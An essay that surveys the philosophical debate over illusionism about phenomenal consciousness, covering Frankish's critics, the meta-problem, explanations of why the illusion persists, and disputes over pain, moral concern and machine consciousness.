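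The appeal to appearances also causes trouble for realists. Ross (2016), in *Illusionism and the Epistemological Problems Facing Phenomenal Realism*, argues that if feels are real, the facts about them don't depend on what anyone believes, so people must be able to be wrong about their present experience even when they attend to it closely. Chalmers had tried to describe such an error with a character, Nancy, who takes a patch in her visual experience to be a uniform colour when its left and right sides are different shades of red. Ross asks what makes it true that her *experience* has two shades. A two-tone square in front of her would not settle this, because the question is about her experience. Chalmers also has to suppose that Nancy isn't paying enough attention, but on Ross's argument a realist must allow the error even if she is.

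Frankish adds an argument of Dennett's about change blindness. In these experiments, an image flickers on and off and part of it changes colour each time, but people can take a while to notice. Suppose you were a subject. If your phenomenal properties were changing before you noticed, you are no authority on them, and for all you know they change constantly. If they changed only when you noticed, they look like products of your judgements, as illusionists say. If you don't know whether they were changing before you noticed, it is hard to see what could settle the matter.

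A realist can accept the first option without contradiction, but can then no longer argue that illusionism is false because seeming and being are the same.

Blackmore (2016), in *Delusions of consciousness*, reaches a similar difficulty through introspection. She once asked herself what she had been conscious of a moment earlier, and remembered having looked at her watch. She could find no way to tell whether the looking had been conscious at the time, and concludes that there is no fact of the matter. She thinks it is a delusion that a stream of consciousness continues when nobody is asking about it, but she does not deny the momentary sensations. Frankish doubts that she can hold this position, because if those sensations are real and physical, scientists should in principle be able to check whether they also occur when she isn't introspecting.

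### How a mind can represent what nothing has

Balog argues that the concept of a feel is simple and direct, so nobody could build it from other concepts. People can think about unicorns, by contrast, because they can combine the ideas of a horse and a horn. If nothing has feels, she says, either our concepts of them manage to refer to properties that nothing has, which would be a miracle, or they refer to nothing and are "mental junk". She suspects that illusionism sounds plausible only because everyone is acquainted with qualia and so easily understands what illusionists deny.

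Balog defends the version of the phenomenal concept strategy in which a thought about a pain contains the pain itself, and she holds that the thought refers to the pain partly because it contains it. (If you tell the dentist that you aren't in pain, you use a different, indirect concept.) In the article, Frankish had objected that putting iron filings into a symbol doesn't make it represent iron. He argued that something in the mind would have to detect the features of the feeling and represent them to the rest of the system. That representation would need its own explanation, which an illusionist could use without the feeling. In the reply, Frankish complains that Balog doesn't say what else, besides containment, fixes the reference.

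In the article, Frankish himself suggests that phenomenal concepts are hybrids. One part is a general idea, which might be innate or learned, of a simple, intrinsic, immediately known property of experience. The other is an ability to recognise a particular kind of sensory state. Together they produce the thought "*this* kind of phenomenal property". The ability picks out a complex physical state, which doesn't fit the general idea, so the whole concept refers to nothing. He compares this to a believer at a séance talking about "that kind of ectoplasm". The believer is responding to something real, perhaps cheesecloth, and the phrase is meaningful, but there is no ectoplasm.

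If this is right, phenomenal concepts only seem simple. Frankish finds some support in pain asymbolia, a condition in which people recognise their pains but don't mind them. The condition suggests that the ordinary concept of pain may contain a separate emotional part. The proposal lets an illusionist avoid both Balog's miracle and her mental junk, since a concept that refers to nothing can still help people keep track of their own states. It does less to explain why the supposed feels seem so rich and vivid. Frankish grants that this isn't easy to explain, but says that realists who appeal to acquaintance haven't explained acquaintance either.

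Balog also accuses Frankish of readmitting what he denies. He claims that someone who knew everything about a creature's introspective representations could not imagine it without an inner life. Balog argues that this makes facts about representation settle what it is like to be the creature, which is conservative realism. She adds that it would make zombies inconceivable, which would remove one of his reasons for treating feels as anomalous. Frankish replies that he wasn't analysing the present notion of what an experience is like. He expects that people may come to think of their inner lives differently as they learn more, just as someone who knows how a trick works can watch it as a series of manipulations. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it makes his claim about inner lives a prediction.

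### Whether "phenomenal" means enough to deny

In *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, Schwitzgebel takes up Frankish's challenge to find a concept of the phenomenal between the inflated and the deflated ones. His examples include the coloured shapes you see when you press your palms against your closed eyes, a mental image of the Eiffel Tower, sudden fear on the road, and a dream. His counterexamples include the growth of your fingernails, your standing intention to stop for lunch at 11:45, and an image flashed too briefly for you to see. He defines phenomenal consciousness as the most obvious feature, to common sense, that the examples have and the counterexamples lack. He asks only that the definition leave room to wonder, at least for a moment, how this feature relates to anything physical or functional. The feature doesn't have to be private,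 ineffable or non-physical.

Frankish welcomes the definition as a neutral description of what both sides want to explain. But he says it fails to meet the challenge because it is neutral: what the examples share might be that they have quasi-phenomenal properties. He gives the same answer to Nida-Rümelin, who also fixes the meaning of her terms by pointing to examples, such as pain and sadness, and to what they have in common.

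Schwitzgebel had already written that quasi-phenomenality was *not* the feature he meant, partly because it closes questions he wants to leave open, such as whether a snail could be conscious without being disposed to judge anything about its experience. But he also allowed that inquiry might show that the obvious feature is functional. If the examples alone fix what "phenomenal consciousness" refers to, Frankish may have given a theory of it instead of denying that it exists. Prinz argues for this conclusion on the grounds that people learn words for feels by pointing, so the words refer to whatever physical states are present when they point. Frankish replies that people may learn a word by pointing and still build a false description into it. Much of this dispute is therefore about how words get their reference.

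Mandik (2016), in *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, argues that "phenomenal" has too little meaning for anyone to affirm or deny that there are phenomenal properties. Philosophers explain "phenomenal" by "qualitative", "qualitative" by "what-it's-like", and so on in a circle. A realist can point inward and say "properties like *that*", but illusionists believe there is nothing to point at. Mandik therefore recommends "qualia quietism", which means giving up the vocabulary. Frankish answers that people get the concept from familiar exercises: attending to the smell of coffee, asking where the colour of an after-image is, imagining that someone else's colours are the reverse of one's own. Children invent some of these for themselves. The resulting concept may be inconsistent, but he thinks it has enough content for the denial of phenomenal properties to be meaningful.

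Rey's commentary partly supports both of them. He compares "consciousness", in the strong sense, to "the sky", a word that is useful in everyday life but doesn't refer to any well-defined thing in nature.

### Realism, physicalism and science

Dennett argues in his commentary that illusionism should be the default theory, for much the same reason Frankish gives: ordinary explanations should be tried before exotic ones. Goff asks what is supposed to be wrong with exotic explanations. He distinguishes claims that are anomalous because they contradict what science has found, like the creationist claim that the world is less than 10,000 years old, from claims that are anomalous only because they go beyond it, like belief in a God who never intervenes. Goff argues that realism about feels is at worst anomalous in the second way.

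Goff's case relies on Russellian monism, the family of views, named after Bertrand Russell, to which Strawson's belongs. Physical science describes things by what they do and leaves open what they are in themselves. Mass, for example, is what resists acceleration and attracts other masses. Suppose hunger goes with activity in a certain part of the hypothalamus. A Russellian monist can say that neuroscience describes what this activity does, and that the feeling of hunger is what it is in itself. The feeling then has effects without interfering with physics. Frankish had complained that Strawson's version spreads feels throughout nature, but Goff points out that not every version does.

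Frankish gives up the charge of inconsistency and argues that the theory explains too little. If feels are the inner nature of things, they make no difference to what scientists can predict. People can't compare their feels with one another's or check that a feel today is the same as yesterday's. He calls the theory a "fifth wheel", to fall back on only if every ordinary explanation fails. Goff would not be much troubled by this, because he offers a metaphysical theory, not a rival to neuroscience. He thinks that introspection gives people reason to believe in feels, and that the success of science gives them no reason to stop. Galileo started mathematical physics by taking colours, tastes and smells out of matter and assigning them to the soul. Goff thinks it would be odd to treat the success of a method that set these qualities aside as evidence that they don't exist.

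Balog makes a related complaint, that illusionism goes with scientism, the belief that science is the best way to study everything. She imagines a being of pure thought that knows all the science of human beings but has never felt anything, and she thinks it would know nothing of value or meaning. Frankish replies that he relies on science only to explain what consciousness is, and doesn't dismiss what the arts or spiritual traditions have to offer. He also cites Garfield, who finds a form of illusionism in Vasubandhu, a Buddhist philosopher who lived long before modern science.

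Tartaglia accepts illusionism but thinks that it undermines physicalism, because people worked out their physical picture of the world from conscious experience. He compares physicalists who call experience an illusion to historians who discover that a thousand years of Egyptology rests on a completely unreliable book, and who must then doubt much of what they believed about Egypt. His alternative starts from dreams. A dreamer who wonders which brain state an experience is identical to will think of the head in the dream, but the experience depends on the head on the pillow, which is not in the dream. Tartaglia suggests that waking experience likewise belongs to a reality beyond space and time, and that we can say nothing substantive about this reality except that it exists.

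Frankish objects that only the phenomenal side of experience is illusory. He can be right that he is seeing a red postbox but wrong that the seeing has a reddish feel, and evolution has made vision mostly accurate about things like postboxes. Tartaglia had considered this distinction and thought it didn't help, because he thinks people are aware of their experiences only through the supposed feels. Frankish has no reason to accept that, since on his view what an experience represents can guide people even if they are wrong about its nature. He also doesn't see how an indescribable reality would help explain consciousness.

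### Illusion, caricature or surrealism

Frankish regards the neuroscientist Graziano's theory as thoroughly illusionist, but Graziano dislikes the word. According to his attention schema theory, the brain uses a simplified model of its attention to control it. Attention is a complicated process in which the brain selects some information and processes it more deeply. The model leaves out this mechanism and depicts something more like a mind taking hold of an apple's colour and shape. A robot with such a model would report a private, indescribable grasp of the apple, as people do. Graziano prefers to call consciousness a "useful caricature" because attention is real and the model tracks it well.

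The other commentary by scientists, from Marinsek and Gazzaniga, concerns patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. Both hemispheres show signs of consciousness. If consciousness is an introspective illusion, then both must be able to introspect, and Marinsek and Gazzaniga tentatively conclude that they can.

Humphrey (2016), in *Redder than Red*, argues that sensations represent how we feel about what is happening to our bodies, such as a thorn piercing the skin. This relation to the stimulus is real, so he denies that sensation is illusory and suggests "surrealism" as a better name. He also thinks "illusionism" is bad politics because it invites ridicule. Frankish replies that if Humphrey means that representing a feel brings a real feel into existence, he has become a realist, but if he means that sensation depicts our real reactions in the language of fictional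 feels, he is still an illusionist. Frankish suspects Humphrey means the latter.

In response to both, Frankish separates two things that he had been calling an illusion. One is the brain's sketchy picture of its own activity. This picture is distorted but useful, and he agrees that "caricature" may describe it better. The other is the judgement, based on that picture, that we are acquainted with a private world of feels. He says this judgement is mistaken and deserves to be called an illusion.

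But Mandik doubts that the judgement is an illusion either. The Müller-Lyer figure, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, gives most people the wrong impression at once. When they look at something green, however, most people don't find the experience magical, and only those with some philosophy are tempted to say that it couldn't arise from a brain. Frankish concedes that introspection alone doesn't produce the judgement, and that people must first have learned to think about experience in a certain way. He replies that the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle that Mandik counts as a cognitive illusion, also misleads only people who have some idea of probability. This is a fair reply, but it brings him closer to the eliminativists. He had distinguished his view from theirs by saying that belief in phenomenal consciousness is more than a theoretical error.

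## How the dispute has developed since 2018

Mandik doubted whether most people have the illusion at all, which raised the question of why anyone judges consciousness to be so hard to explain. Realists could take up this question as well as illusionists. Chalmers (2018) named it the meta-problem in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* and argued that every theory of consciousness should answer it. According to Closer To Truth's *meta problem of consciousness*, 39 colleagues responded in a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*.

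### The meta-problem

People say things like "I can't see how consciousness could be physical". Chalmers calls these statements problem reports, and the dispositions behind them problem intuitions. The central ones are that consciousness is hard to explain, that it is non-physical or fundamental, that we know our own in a special way, and that zombies or people with inverted colours are possible. Reports are behaviour, so explaining them is one of the easy problems. The explanation should be topic-neutral, which means that it makes no mention of consciousness. Frankish's illusion problem is the same task with the added assumption that the intuitions are wrong. (Chalmers had suggested the name "illusion problem" to Frankish, who had been calling it the "magic problem".)

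Chalmers also uses the meta-problem to test realist theories. If consciousness is a certain process, that process should help explain why people report being conscious and find consciousness puzzling. According to global workspace theory, for example, information is conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its systems at once. This may explain why people can report the information, but not why they think being conscious of it is mysterious.

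The 2016 article had borrowed from Chalmers the debunking argument, that our beliefs about consciousness are unjustified if consciousness plays no part in explaining them. In 2018 he gave three replies:

- An experience may be a component of the belief about it, in which case no explanation of the belief leaves consciousness out.
- Acquaintance with experience may justify the belief, whatever caused it.
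- An explanation can leave something out without showing that it is irrelevant. A neuroscientist could explain your belief in a table by describing only your brain, and the same brain activity could occur with no table there. If a table did cause it, your belief is still well founded.

Frankish rejects acquaintance, so the second reply won't persuade him. The third is better, but it requires consciousness to play a causal role. Chalmers is attracted to the idea that consciousness carries out the processes that produce the intuitions. He admits that it still seems lucky that our intuitions are true, because on his view the same causal structure could have operated without consciousness, as in a zombie. He concludes that realists need major new ideas to remove this coincidence.

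Physicalists can reply more easily, since they can count feels among the physical causes of the beliefs. Balog (2023), in *The Abolition of Phenomena*, adds that a neuroscientific explanation may refer to conscious states in its own vocabulary, without using the word "consciousness".

In *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness*, Frankish (2019) asked realists what could justify our continued confidence that consciousness exists if we had explained every intuition about it in topic-neutral terms. He calls this the hard meta-problem, and expects any answer to require substantial metaphysical commitments, such as a non-physical mind or a mysterious intrinsic subjectivity. He prefers to conclude that there was never anything else to explain. This is again an argument from economy, and it has little force against Balog, who thinks the explanation of our intuitions would refer to experiences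 under another name.

White, in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, doubts that the new problem will help anyone decide between the main positions. Each can give its own account of the problem reports, and White argues that we can't tell which account is correct without already assuming one of the positions. White may be too pessimistic about the details, since illusionists have proposed quite different mechanisms for introspection and psychologists could in principle rule one out. But a realist could accept whichever mechanism survived and still say that the experience itself needs explaining.

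### Why the illusion is so hard to accept

In 2016, Kammerer asked why illusionism sounds incoherent as well as false. In *Can you believe it?*, he named this the illusion meta-problem and argued that the leading illusionist theories had not solved it. Graziano had compared resistance to illusionism with resistance to Newton's discovery that white light is a mixture of colours, which people found hard to believe because vision presents white as pure. Kammerer thinks that consciousness is different. You are extremely confident that you have two hands, but you can easily imagine being wrong, perhaps because you are dreaming. It is hard to say what it would mean to be wrong about having a visual experience of a friend's red dress, because seeming to have the experience appears to be enough to make it real.

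One could answer that we merely lack an alternative picture, as people did before anyone had developed non-Euclidean geometry. Kammerer replies that even then, people could vaguely suppose that reality was not as it appeared. Kant had said roughly this about space. With consciousness, even the vague thought is puzzling. A theory that explained why would help illusionists, because they could then say that their view predicts that people will find it implausible.

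Shabasson (2021), in *Illusionism about Phenomenal Consciousness*, tries to explain both the illusion and the resistance, using three assumptions about the mind:

- **Introspective opacity.** You can't observe the brain process that sorts your sensory states. When you look at a tomato, the process reads the neural signature of your visual state and gives you only the result, roughly "I am having a red experience".
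- **The infallibility intuition.** Such judgements seem incapable of being wrong. If you doubt that the tomato is red, you can look again, but looking again won't tell you whether it *seemed* red a moment ago. Shabasson suggests that judgements seem infallible when we have no means of checking them and no tendency to try.
- **The justification constraint.** Anyone who makes a judgement believes, at least tacitly, that they have a reason for it. It would be absurd to say "It is raining, but I have no reason to believe that it is".

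Given these assumptions, introspection sets off an unconscious inference, which we can reconstruct as follows:

1. I know infallibly that I am having a red experience.
2. Something must therefore justify my judgement. I can't introspect the neural properties that prompted it, so I infer that some other property is present. This is phenomenal redness.
3. In the same way, I infer phenomenal greenness when I look at grass. It must be a different property, because a property that supported both judgements equally would justify neither.
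4. Different properties must differ in what they are like. These two seem to have no parts, so I could tell them apart only by grasping each as a whole.
5. I therefore judge that I have grasped what each one is like. Since I am unaware of having inferred anything, the grasp seems direct.

On this theory nobody has an inner picture of phenomenal redness, accurate or not. People who contemplate the red feel are convinced that they are contemplating something, but there is nothing there to contemplate. The theory therefore doesn't have to explain how a brain state could represent a feel that nothing has, which Frankish had admitted was a tough question. It also explains some of the problem intuitions simply. The feel seems indescribable because there is no content to describe, and private because there is no content to compare with anyone else's. It seems non-physical because no physical property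 could strike us as matching it. Shabasson points out that no *non-physical* property would do so either, since if a dualist proposed one as the explanation of consciousness, we could still imagine a zombie that had it.

Illusionism then seems incoherent because it contradicts a conclusion that appears to follow logically from premises we take to be certain. By contrast, the idea that we are living in a computer simulation seems only wildly improbable.

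Shabasson says that parts of the theory are speculative, and it also faces a problem about thoughts. The judgement "I am thinking about Paris" comes from a hidden process, seems certain, and is no easier to check than a judgement about a sensation. Yet it does not usually give people the impression of a simple, indescribable quality. Chalmers mentions belief as an obvious objection to his own earlier idea that any state carrying information might seem qualitative to a mind that introspected it. Shabasson needs some further difference between thoughts and sensations to explain why only sensations produce the illusion so strongly.

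Balog thinks that this difference is acquaintance, and that nobody can describe it in topic-neutral terms. To show this, she imagines yogis who can pick out some of their own brain states just by having them, though these states have no feel. She expects that the yogis would not come to believe these states had a special nature. If she is right, whatever their concepts share with ours can't be what makes us puzzled. Shabasson's theory, however, implies that the yogis would infer special properties too if they thought their judgements infallible. Balog's example therefore assumes much of what it is meant to show, but the contrast between thoughts and sensations doesn't depend on it.

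An illusionist theory also has to explain why the illusion persists when people stop believing it. Armstrong had compared the supposed non-physical nature of the mind to a stage trick in which a black cloth hides a woman's head against a dark background. Spectators don't see a head, so they think they see that there isn't one. As Shabasson reports, Kammerer objects that a trick like this stops working once people understand it. He thinks that the theories of Dennett and Graziano, in which people draw a mistaken conclusion from a simplified picture of the brain, would make the illusion too weak. Shabasson answers that the mistaken inference happens in a part of the mind that beliefs can't affect.

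### How widespread the intuitions are

Shabasson assumes that the problem intuitions are widely shared, but allows that people without philosophical training may need a thought experiment to bring them out. Chalmers also thinks they extend well beyond philosophy, but he treats this as an empirical question. In 2018 he knew of no experiments on whether ordinary people find zombies conceivable.

The closest evidence came from a 2010 study by Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery. Their participants were much more likely to say that a robot could see red than that it could feel pain. Philosophers count both as phenomenal states, so Sytsma and Machery concluded that ordinary people have no single category of phenomenal consciousness to be puzzled by. Chalmers replied that words like "see" and "pain" each have a functional and a phenomenal reading, and that "pain" suggests the phenomenal one more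 strongly. He had made this point in 1996, so he regards the result as one he predicted.

Both interpretations fit the result. The study supports Mandik insofar as it suggests that people lack the general concept, but they might still be puzzled about pain or colour in particular. In a commentary on Chalmers, Irvine says that researchers still have to design studies that accurately track intuitions about consciousness, and suggests linguistic and ethnographic methods as well as experiments. If the intuitions depend heavily on culture or education, illusionists who derive them from the basic workings of introspection will have to explain why some people don't have them.

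### What the brain might be misrepresenting

In *Illusionism Big and Small*, Graziano (2024) starts with a man called Bob who says he has a subjective experience of an apple, and traces this claim back through the brain. Speech networks produce the words, and higher cognitive networks supply the thought. Graziano argues that these networks must get their information from a more automatic model, which depicts Bob as having an experience. He then asks what this model represents, and calls the unknown thing Item 1.

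Graziano objects to the obvious answer, that Item 1 is the feeling itself. He says theories of consciousness usually try to explain how neurons produce a feeling, but not how the feeling then affects neurons so that Bob can talk about it. Having something in your brain doesn't by itself enable you to report it. You can't introspect the complex pattern of blood flow in your brain, for instance. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who thinks a feeling is something more than the physical processes that produce it, but physicalists who identify the two can say that neurons detect the feeling whenever they detect the process.

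Graziano considers several other candidates. One is the integration of information in the brain, which integrated information theory identifies with consciousness. Another is the global workspace, and a third is attention, as in his own attention schema theory. In each case he adds a simplified model of it and attributes the apparent magic to the model. He argues that a brain would benefit from modelling its workspace or its attention, because a system controls something better with a model of it. He is less sure what use a model of integrated information would be. He thinks these candidates may be partial views of one process, the deep and selective processing of information.

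Graziano also considers "hard illusionism", on which there is no Item 1, the real thing that the model represents. He thinks this unlikely, since evolution would probably not have given almost everyone a model that uses resources but represents nothing. Frankish doesn't hold this view either, since his quasi-phenomenal properties would count as Item 1. Chalmers lists Graziano among those who reject strong illusionism, but Graziano and Frankish seem to disagree more about what to call consciousness than about the brain.

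### What illusionists deny

Niikawa (2021), in *Illusionism and Definitions of Phenomenal Consciousness*, argues that the whole dispute is basically of this kind. Niikawa compares six ways of explaining the term:

- the phrase "what it is like";
- pointing inwards at one's own experience;
- thought experiments such as zombies;
- what science has found out about qualities like colour;
- theoretical properties such as being ineffable or intrinsic;
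- the claim that for consciousness there is no difference between appearance and reality.

For each sense of "phenomenal consciousness", Niikawa asks whether we can reasonably doubt that phenomenal consciousness exists. Reasonable doubt requires a good reason, not just the possibility of error. On an ordinary reading of "what it is like", for example, a headache is phenomenally conscious if you feel some way in having it. Niikawa finds no sense in which only one side can reasonably doubt that phenomenal consciousness exists. Illusionists have chosen a sense that permits doubt, and their opponents have chosen one that excludes it.

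This is a plausible account of why some philosophers find illusionism too ridiculous to discuss, but Niikawa sets aside realists like Chalmers who take the view seriously. Chalmers agrees that the choice of what to call "phenomenal consciousness" is partly verbal. But he thinks the term should refer to whatever our introspective concepts are supposed to pick out, and that these are not concepts of what a state does. He also agrees with Frankish that only strong illusionism could dissolve the hard problem. Weak illusionists still have to explain why there is something it is like to be us, even if consciousness is not intrinsic, ineffable or non-physical. So Chalmers and Frankish largely agree about what illusionism denies, but disagree about whether phenomenal consciousness exists.

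Many realists think they can settle this without further evidence. Their main premise, which Beghetto calls No-Gap, is that the appearance of a phenomenal property and its reality are indistinguishable. Giovanni Merlo bases an argument on Saul Kripke's remark that to be in the same epistemic situation as someone in pain is to be in pain. Matt Duncan appeals to acquaintance, which he thinks can't occur unless its object exists. Balog compares our knowledge of present experience to Descartes's certainty that he was thinking. She argues that "I am aware of what appears to be an experience, but it doesn't exist" is self-refuting, because forming the thought requires awareness of the experience.

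Beghetto replies that illusionists can reject No-Gap because they think introspection can misrepresent experiences. To rule this out, a realist needs infallible knowledge of experience, which Anna Giustina has proposed we get from a primitive kind of introspection that works through acquaintance. Beghetto objects that a weak definition of infallibility is compatible with illusionism, while under a definition strong enough to exclude illusionism, primitive introspection no longer seems to provide infallible *knowledge*. If this objection succeeds, realists can't dismiss illusionism as incoherent, though they may still have better reasons to believe in feels than illusionists have to deny them.

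### Pain and moral concern

Chalmers doesn't think that illusionism is incoherent either. He thinks that it is false, and gives a very short argument:

1. People sometimes feel pain.
2. If strong illusionism is true, nobody feels pain.
3. So strong illusionism is false.

If feeling pain is a functional matter, Frankish accepts the first premise but would reject the second. Chalmers replies that it is obvious in introspection that we feel pain in the *phenomenal* sense. An illusionist should deny this and say that our brains merely register damage and evaluate it negatively. The illusionist can add that the theory predicts we will find the denial incredible. Chalmers grants the prediction, but says that his evidence is the pain, not the fact that he finds it obvious. He admits that the illusionist's side of this exchange is more interesting. The argument will persuade people who think that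 pain itself can be evidence, independently of how they represent it, but Frankish disputes that it can.

Other realists have been less patient, including Galen Strawson, who called the denial of consciousness "the most remarkable episode in the whole history of ideas" in a 2017 lecture that Chalmers quotes. Chalmers also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that the zombie argument may be the "most deranged idea in all of philosophy". He thinks neither side has a satisfactory answer to the charge of absurdity. In his view, illusionists would have to explain how having a mind without phenomenal consciousness could be like *this*, and explaining only our judgements seems to him to miss the point.

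Balog argues that illusionism is harmful as well as wrong. She gives the being of pure thought from her 2016 commentary the name Zombie-Mary, and imagines her witnessing a roadside accident. Zombie-Mary feels no horror or sadness, and Balog thinks she can't have moral concepts, because we understand good and bad through our experience of suffering and flourishing. Balog argues that if illusionists are right, we are all like Zombie-Mary. Our moral concepts would be illusory, and we couldn't suffer in the sense that matters.

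Balog says that Zombie-Mary has no gut reaction to the accident, but also that she is a physical duplicate of an ordinary person. A physical duplicate would go pale, rush to help and have trouble sleeping afterwards. An illusionist can say that we find Zombie-Mary alien because we picture someone who does none of this. Balog considers the related reply that value depends on desires and goals, understood as dispositions, and answers that this changes the concept of value. Frankish responded in 2024 that experience still matters if illusionism is true, and that illusionism changes only the explanation of why it matters.

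Balog also predicts that people who come to believe illusionism will care less about themselves and others. She cites a 2007 study by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, in which the more people thought a creature was capable of experience, the more they wanted to avoid harming it. She also cites recent studies that link belief in a soul with helping others and with well-being. These studies are weak evidence about illusionism, because illusionists still attribute pain and fear to people and animals, and someone can disbelieve in souls without disbelieving in feels. Balog accepts that if illusionism were true, we would have to believe it even if we came to care less about ourselves and others.

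The same disagreement extends to machines. In 1987 Chalmers argued that almost any intelligent machine would say it was conscious and be puzzled about it, and that a convincing theory must therefore count machines as conscious. Frankish predicted in 2016 that humanoid robots would provoke conflicting intuitions. He has since argued that moral concern should depend on a system's interests, not its reports of inner qualities.
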